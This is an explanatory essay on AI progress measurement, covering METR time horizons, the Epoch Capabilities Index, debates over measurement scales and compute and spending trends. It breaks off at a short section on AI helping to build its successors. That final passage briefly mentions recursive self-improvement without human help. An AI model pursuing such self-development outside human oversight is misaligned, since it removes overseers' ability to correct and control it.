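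METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect, making its time horizons shorter. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, it would probably take that person more than six hours to finish, but METR leaves the attempt out. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in task times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

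Errors in the task lengths would distort the doubling time if they differed between short and long tasks. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the other 26. If those estimates were all double the true times, the newest models' horizons could be overstated by up to one doubling, while older models' horizons would barely change because those models fail nearly all of these tasks. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

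Errors in estimated task lengths may have exaggerated the growth measured on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench lengths are estimates of how long engineers would need after a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that, for the easier tasks, these estimates are too low for an outsider. That would make the older models' horizons too short and the growth since then look too fast.

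### Is ten times as long always as much harder?

An exponential trend in task length would be easiest to interpret if each doubling made tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using the data to estimate how difficulty changes with the time humans need instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose roughly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

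The best models passed through this easy range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those two years may therefore reflect a gap in the difficulty of the tasks rather than unusually fast improvement. This doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 12 hours, where each doubling was a substantial step.

Very long tasks may be easier than their length suggests, because people can divide them up. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. Cotra argues that most long projects can partly be divided in this way. A month-long software project usually splits into parts such as the checkout page and the stock list, whereas several people can't usefully share an hour of tracking down a bug, because each step depends on the last. If AI agents could reliably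 do two-week tasks, they might be able to work on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing the project and handing out pieces to the rest.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because someone has to understand the whole project to divide it well. Splitting a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it, which would give no extra credit for work that divides easily. On that scale, the length of the tasks AI can complete might grow more slowly than METR's figures suggest.

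### Why 50%?

A 50% success rate is far too low for many jobs. Thomas Kwa, the original study's first author, wrote for METR (2026), in reply to misreadings of the study, that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours.

Horizons are much shorter when models must succeed more often. In the original study, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from the performance of AI models instead of timing people, put the best models' horizons at about two hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%.

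METR replies that the growth rate is the same at either standard. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. By the formula above, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon whenever β stays the same, so both double at the same rate. The agreement shows that β hasn't changed much from older models to newer ones.

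A 99% horizon would be more useful for critical work, but METR can't measure one yet. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes, even a perfect system would pass only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, but nobody has tested this.

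### Beyond software

METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The same method gave similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models interpret images poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

Exponential growth can close a fortyfold to hundredfold gap fairly quickly, because the gap is only 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for visual computer use double every seven months, they are three to four years behind those for software. METR found roughly exponential growth in the other fields it studied, but from very different starting points.

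In some fields, a time horizon makes little sense because long tasks are hardly any harder for AI than short ones. METR leaves out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Price should be a reasonable guide to how long a job takes, and Kwa still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

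Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Developers train models heavily on such problems because automatic checks can reward every correct answer. To see whether this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. That supports the trend, though even the messiest tasks could be checked automatically.

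The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on test design "borderline above the bar", when every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

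The working-week horizon therefore applies to tasks whose results a computer can check. Horizons for everyday work may be far shorter, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites much shorter ones from inside OpenAI and Google.

### Comparing AI with fallible people

METR holds AI to the same success rate at every task length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. A 50% success rate might be poor on a ten-minute task and excellent on a three-month project. Comparing AI with people's actual success rates would therefore make the trend steeper.

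To see how much steeper, suppose people succeed half the time on 80-hour tasks and β is 1 for both people and AI. People then complete a t-hour task with probability 80/(80 + t), and an AI with a 50% horizon of h hours completes it with probability h/(h + t). We can define the AI's relative horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half as often as people. Setting h/(h + t) equal to half of 80/(80 + t) gives t = 40h/(40 − h).

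| 50% horizon | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative horizon | 2.7 hours | 5.7 hours | 13.3 hours | 40 hours | No limit |

Each step doubles the ordinary horizon, but the relative horizon grows by a factor of 2.1, then 2.3, then 3. When the ordinary horizon reaches 40 hours, the relative horizon becomes infinite, because the AI then succeeds more than half as often as people on tasks of every length. So if the horizon METR measures grew exponentially, the horizon relative to people would grow faster than exponentially.

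The reasoning is sound, but nobody knows how large the effect is. The effect hardly matters while AI's horizon is far below people's, as on the left of the table. The 80-hour figure is an assumption, and METR's data don't provide a good substitute. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on its longer tasks succeeded, but METR discounts many of the failures because they had little to do with the tasks' difficulty.

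Kwa accepts a related argument that growth must become superexponential at some point if AI is to do everything people can, because such an AI would have an infinite time horizon. There is little data on when or how sharply this would happen, and forecasts depend heavily on both. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing the assumption about how quickly doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

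## Has progress sped up, and does the answer depend on the scale?

AI progress seems to have sped up in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. METR's shrinking doubling times suggest this, but METR also changed its tasks, so a second measure is useful. The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks to rate models on a single scale. Progress on the ECI looks like a straight line that became about twice as steep, while much the same progress looks exponential on METR's scale. Nobody has established what counts as an equal step in AI ability, which we would need to know to choose between the two descriptions.

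### How the index joins benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for the short time when it is neither too hard nor too easy for the best models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, combines about 40 benchmarks of very different difficulty to show a longer trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A logistic function links them to the score:

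score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise from there, and it is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty.

This invented example shows how the method compares two models that were never given the same test. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

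| | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | – | 73% | 4 |

The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. The middle model scored 88% on the same test, which places it two units higher, at 2. Its 27% on the hard test places it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the hard test is at 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, which places it one unit above that test, at 4. The formula also gives estimates for the scores missing from the table. The old model would get about 5% on the hard test, and the new model would get about 98% on the easy test.

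Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 165 is not 10% better than GPT-5. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI refits the index to new data, according to Globaia, which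 charts the index on its website.

A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the method explains about 81% of the variation in scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the opposite. More recently, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra a record 166 overall and 170 for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A top score doesn't mean a model can do a job, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

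### From 8 points a year to 15

Epoch AI first reported a speed-up using scores up to December 2025. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, a 90% acceleration. Ho and colleagues also put the break in April 2024 and found that growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their own scale. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so these rates are roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The two results are based largely on the same data, so they don't confirm each other.

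This method of finding breaks isn't very trustworthy by itself. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data in which progress never sped up, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The best of the other models improved by 6 points a year. The table shows some of the record scores, with 90% ranges. The last score comes from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026.

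| Model | Release | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

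The separate lines help to explain why the break seemed to come in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. Reasoning models therefore brought a sudden jump of nearly five points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A single line with one bend can't jump, so it has to turn upwards early to reach the higher level in time, and the break could therefore appear in April even if nothing special happened that spring.

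The pace then held steady for almost two years. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. On this scale, progress sped up once and didn't keep accelerating.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be the start of another change in the trend, but one model is not enough to distinguish a new trend from a single high score. Its score of 174 is six points above the current trend, which would reach that level about five months later. The score is just inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for mid-November, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. Some of the gap may also come from refitting, since GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 in Lee's article to 169 in the November newsletter.

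### Eight curves and four measures

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom. A fairer test is to ask which curve best predicts models that hadn't come out when the curve was fitted. Epoch AI did this in its study of April 2026, using four measures:

- The ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
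- An index of mathematical ability, built from answers to individual questions in several sets of maths problems, from school competitions to research-level questions.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems. They get five attempts and no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers that the computer calculates to fit each curve to the data.

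| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change once |
| Line with an optional bend | A straight line, or two that meet | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
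| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

METR's measure is a logarithm of task length, so the straight line means that task length grows exponentially. The exponential curve means that the doubling time shrinks by the same factor every year.

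The researchers first fitted each curve to only the early models, up to June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for METR. They measured how far the curve's predictions missed the later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. The main conclusions stayed the same when they tried several ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-breaking models, or filling in the days between releases so that a burst of small updates wouldn't look like faster progress.

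Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The study tested how firm the rankings of the curves were by leaving out one model or a block of days at a time. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best, so the study can't determine how fast progress is now, or whether the speed-up happened all at once or is still going on.

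For WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. The test allows few attempts and no tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent training at tests of this kind, which could explain why progress on it didn't speed up. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a real break could easily go unnoticed.

The evidence behind "three out of four" is also narrower than it sounds. Most of the benchmarks in the mathematics index are also used in the ECI, so those two measures partly repeat each other. All three cover mostly mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

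### One trend on three scales

A steady rise on one scale can be exponential on another. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons and found that ability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon. They fitted the relationship to about 60% of the models that had both numbers and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. The formula is

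h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where h is the time horizon in minutes. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of three hours, close to METR's 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours.

The best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Over a year, C becomes C + 0.55 and the 4.58 cancels out, so the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6. It therefore doubles about every four months. (The figure is five months in the paper's main text but four in its footnote.) The 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain in ability is 0.45 to 0.67 units, which corresponds to 5-fold to 12-fold yearly growth in the horizon.

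The table continues this straight line for three years from GPT-5. The last row adds an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 4.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.65 | 3.20 | 3.75 | 4.30 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours | 23 hours | 175 hours | 1,330 hours |
| Benchmark score | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Every row covers the same models, but someone could describe their progress over these three years as steady, explosive or stalled after a surge, depending on which row they used.

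The conversion formula also links the two speed-ups. It implies that the horizon doubles with each rise of about 4.5 ECI points. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double about every seven months, and at 15 points a year, in slightly less than four months. These are close to the doubling times that METR reports for its longer and shorter periods. When linear growth on the ECI gets faster, exponential growth on METR's scale therefore gets steeper.

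### Does any scale have equal steps?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that none of these rows is the right one, because no measure of AI ability is an interval scale. On an interval scale, every unit stands for the same difference. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 31. Without equal units, nobody can say whether AI is improving faster than it used to. Calling ability exponential also requires a true zero, because it is a claim about multiples. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

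The size of a step on the ECI depends on the choice of a logistic curve, even though the ECI looks like an interval scale. Suppose a model's score on some benchmark goes from 50% to 73% one year and to 88% the next. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, each rise is one unit, so progress is steady. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler curve, on which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stop. On that curve the gains are 23 points and then 15, so progress is slowing. Both curves fitted their data almost equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation.

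IQ has the same weakness. Test designers define the step from 85 to 100 as equal to the step from 130 to 145, but nobody has discovered that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. Lewis grants that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad shape of the ECI chart. A deeper problem is that the method assumes every benchmark has the same basic curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data are enough to rank models but not to measure the distances between them.

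One test of the argument is whether different measures agree on how the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 compares with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By Ho and colleagues' method, GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the second jump is about 1.6 times the first. On METR's scale, according to Lewis, it is about 30 times the first. Many people who used the models felt that the second jump was smaller than the first. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made each improvement less noticeable, and that scores for old models are unreliable. Even so, two scales that measure the same thing in equal steps shouldn't give ratios that differ by a factor of nearly 20.

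Time horizons seem to avoid the problem because hours are equal units with a true zero, but Lewis objects that they are a strange measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 added more ability than all previous AI progress combined.

This is less absurd than it sounds. Whenever something doubles, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it, and this is also true of savings that grow exponentially. But the example does show that people don't mean task length when they talk about ability. The claim that task length doubles every four months is clear, and Lewis's argument doesn't refute it. The argument does undermine the inference that AI therefore becomes twice as capable every four months.

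Lewis also suggests that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, so task length could grow exponentially even when an AI's ability doesn't. A child who is still learning multiplication needs a little longer than an adult for 7 × 8, but an average adult might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions often use models in which each step in difficulty multiplies the time. If an AI's ability rose by one such step a year, its time horizon would grow exponentially, but only because of how the time people need increases with difficulty.

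METR's results fit this idea. Each time the horizon doubles, the share of tasks completed rises by about six percentage points, so the share itself rises in roughly straight lines. But this pattern also depends on METR's choice of tasks, whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. With a different mix of tasks, equal gains in the share completed would not match equal numbers of doublings.

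Elo ratings don't solve the problem either. They measure the odds of winning, which are nearly the same thing as skill at chess, but not as skill at mathematics. Even in chess the two can differ. The best programs would never lose to a person in thousands of games, yet few people would call them thousands of times better.

Lewis doesn't claim that every scale is equally good, since people can often compare gaps as well as rank things. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, it is reasonable to think that ability rises more nearly in proportion to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the power of 250. Temperature scales once had this problem too. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed because the two liquids expand slightly differently. Physicists eventually found a theory they could use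 to choose a scale, but AI researchers don't have one.

### What survives a change of scale?

Some claims about progress, such as that one model is better than another, hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out two months before GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, and scored five ECI points higher, with no overlap between their 90% ranges. Stretching or squeezing the scale could change the size of that gap but not which model scored higher. It also wouldn't change lengths of time, such as how many months the best models took to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's.

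Whether progress is gradually accelerating depends on the scale. The time horizons in the table above accelerate sharply while ability rises in a straight line, and the reverse can happen too. For any measure that curves smoothly upwards, there is another scale on which it rises in a straight line.

By contrast, if AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, every smooth scale would show the doubling. Suppose that ability rises by 1 unit a year until it reaches 10, and then by 2 units a year. If we square every value, the speed at that moment goes from 20 a year to 40, which is still a doubling. The same is true of any smooth change of scale, because the new scale stretches the steps just before and just after the break by the same factor.

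This is less clear in real data, because a record-breaking model appears only every couple of months. Researchers have to compare a year or more on each side of the break, which is long enough for the stretching to matter. Even at a constant pace of 0.55 units a year, the time horizon gains 7.6 times as many hours in one year as in the year before, so researchers compare doubling times instead of hours gained.

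Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but by different amounts. In its first analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The two percentages would match if the ECI were an exact linear function of the logarithm of the time horizon. With so few models, a six-month difference in the dates is unsurprising, and the 40% may be imprecise. Together, the estimates are much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that its pace doubled.

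### Could the tests have produced the break?

Changing the scale can create a false break in the trend if the scale has a kink at that point. Lewis thinks this may have happened, and that the ECI and METR's time horizon may share the fault.

Developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, just as researchers were producing many new benchmarks. Most of these tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were best at. If such tests make up a growing share of an index of general ability, the index increasingly measures reasoning, and reasoning models' scores rise faster than their general ability. Lewis reran the ECI's published code and found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separated models more sharply.

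METR's tasks are similarly divided between single steps and longer tasks that take many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 independent steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up when models move from single steps to longer tasks.

WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark rather than several joined together, and it showed no break. The bend in the mathematics index also looked smaller to Lewis than the one in the ECI, as expected if the mathematics tests had changed less. This explanation fits the results, but so does Epoch AI's. If developers trained reasoning models mainly on problems with answers that a computer can check, then progress should speed up on the ECI, METR's tasks and the mathematics index, but not on WeirdML. Lewis accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive. Steeper slopes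 needn't distort the index, since the method estimates each benchmark's slope to correct for it.

The timing counts somewhat against Lewis's account of METR's trend. The single-step tasks take at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so the best models had mostly crossed the seam a year and a half before October 2024. But models with horizons of a few minutes still fail some very short tasks, so the seam could have made part of the difference.

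Tests older than reasoning models are useful here because nobody can have designed them with those models in mind. GPQA Diamond dates from November 2023, and the best score on it more than doubled in 2024, which shows that the new models' gains weren't confined to new tests. But GPQA has no earlier scores to compare with, so it can't show whether progress sped up.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether the speed-up came from companies tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. They compared models' scores on benchmarks for which leading companies had published results with their scores on other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months' worth of progress, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. So tuning probably didn't cause the speed-up. The check can't rule out Lewis's explanation, because a benchmark can favour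 reasoning models even if no company has reported a score on it.

A better check would be to recalculate the index with only the older benchmarks and see whether the break is still there. Lewis decided against it because many older benchmarks are too easy for today's models, which leaves so little data that even a real break could go undetected.

The two explanations are closer than they seem. If Lewis is right, models still became much better at mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning in 2024, but it is a mistake to call this a speed-up in AI ability as a whole. Epoch AI makes nearly the same point when it warns about untested fields.

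## What drives the trend, and can it last?

AI has improved at a steady pace partly because developers multiply their resources every year. If that growth slows, progress should slow too, unless AI becomes useful enough in research to make up for it. Whether people expect the pace since 2024 to fade, hold or rise depends mostly on how strong they think these two effects are.

### Equal gains need multiplied inputs

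Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Its prediction error falls in a regular way as they use more computing power, a pattern called a scaling law. In its simplest form, the law is

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the total computing power that goes into training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, close to what early studies of language models found, ten times as much computing power cuts the error by 11%. This is true whether the developer starts with a small model or a huge one. Halving the error takes about a million times as much.

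Models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks. Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power because they get more out of each calculation, so researchers often multiply the two and call the result effective compute. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that it grows about tenfold a year. Before the speed-up in 2024, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year, so the table assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 8 points. It shows three ways effective compute could grow over four years, starting from 1 unit. The last column uses the rough rule that time horizons double with every 4.5 ECI points.

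| Growth in effective compute | Units in year 4 | ECI gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Rise in time horizon over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 10,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 138-fold |
| Threefold a year | 81 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 11-fold |
| 9 units a year | 37 | 8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 7-fold |

In the top row, the ECI score rises 8 points every year, but the developer has to add 9 units to gain those points in the first year and 9,000 in the fourth. In the bottom row, the developer adds 9 units every year, and the yearly gains soon become very small.

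### How fast the inputs are growing

Computing power is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip led a surge in capacity in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests any further slowdown could reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia's figures up to July 2026 didn't include sales of its new Rubin chips.

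Epoch AI's other measures of computing power give different growth rates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a frontier language model | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5–6 months |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Total capacity of AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
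| Capacity of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

The last two rows are easy to reconcile because the 3.3-fold growth in total capacity, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, is an average that includes the surge of 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the latest year, close to the growth in quarterly sales.

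Capacity to run agents grew much faster than that, largely because newer chips run models more efficiently than you would expect from their raw arithmetic speed. For example, running a large model also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Epoch AI expects this growth in capacity to slow.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. That growth can't outpace the supply of chips forever. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the runs' share of that capacity doubles every year. Starting from 1%, the largest run would need all of it in less than seven years. Developers could delay this a little by training for longer.

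### Money, memory and data

Demand doesn't seem to be the limit at the moment. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. According to Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, is holding back the production of AI hardware. McKinsey also describes slow construction of power plants and data centres, which can cause further delays.

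Money could become a tighter limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Li and Bye put spending on chips and data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If it started at $500 billion, five years of 2.5-fold growth would take it to about $49 trillion, or around two-fifths of the world's current annual output. Growth in spending will therefore almost certainly slow within a few years, unless AI makes the world economy far bigger.

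Revenue is growing quickly too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Much of this apparently superexponential growth comes from adding two exponentials with different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total's growth rate rises towards tenfold as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

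A panel of experts convened by Stanford University thinks scaling is already reaching its limits. The university's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel every five years to assess the field, and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the latest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But it thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

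The data shortage is most serious for human-written text. It matters less for mathematics and programming, where models can produce their own attempts and a computer can check them. The panel also expects progress to continue from other sources. If spending on hardware stayed flat, the other two factors that Genewein and colleagues list, cheaper computing and better algorithms, would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year (1.5 × 3). By the rule behind the first table, the ECI would then rise by about 5 points a year instead of 8. The real slowdown might be larger, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

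### Was the speed-up a one-off?

Reinforcement learning probably contributed a lot to the speed-up in 2024. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model is adjusted to make the successful approaches more likely. Developers use it heavily to train reasoning models, the first of which came out that September.

One argument that this boost has to fade is that it came from scaling up something that had been tiny. Suppose that reinforcement learning takes up 0.1% of a developer's training budget, and that the developer raises this share tenfold each year, to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. After that, there is no more of the budget to shift. If the budget itself grows fivefold a year, spending on reinforcement learning grows 50-fold a year during the shift and only fivefold afterwards. If every tenfold increase in spending brings the same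 gain, the yearly gains from reinforcement learning then fall by about 60%. Since real developers also have to pay for other kinds of training, the slowdown would start before the share reached 100%.

On this view, time horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months in 2026 or 2027, but they would stay above the old trend. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, they would be about 11 times as long as under the old trend, a level that trend would take another two years to reach.

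The slowdown hadn't shown up by November 2026. The best ECI scores had risen at much the same pace for two years, and METR's latest doubling time was 3.6 months. That is evidence against an early slowdown, but one could still come in 2027. Developers rarely publish how they divide their training budgets, so outsiders can't tell how close reinforcement learning is to its limit. The gains from reinforcement learning may also be shrinking already, with something else making up the difference. The obvious candidate is AI's contribution to research.

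### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic is handing a growing share of this work to AI, which speeds it up. Taken far enough, the trend would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic says that its systems can't do this yet and that it isn't inevitable.

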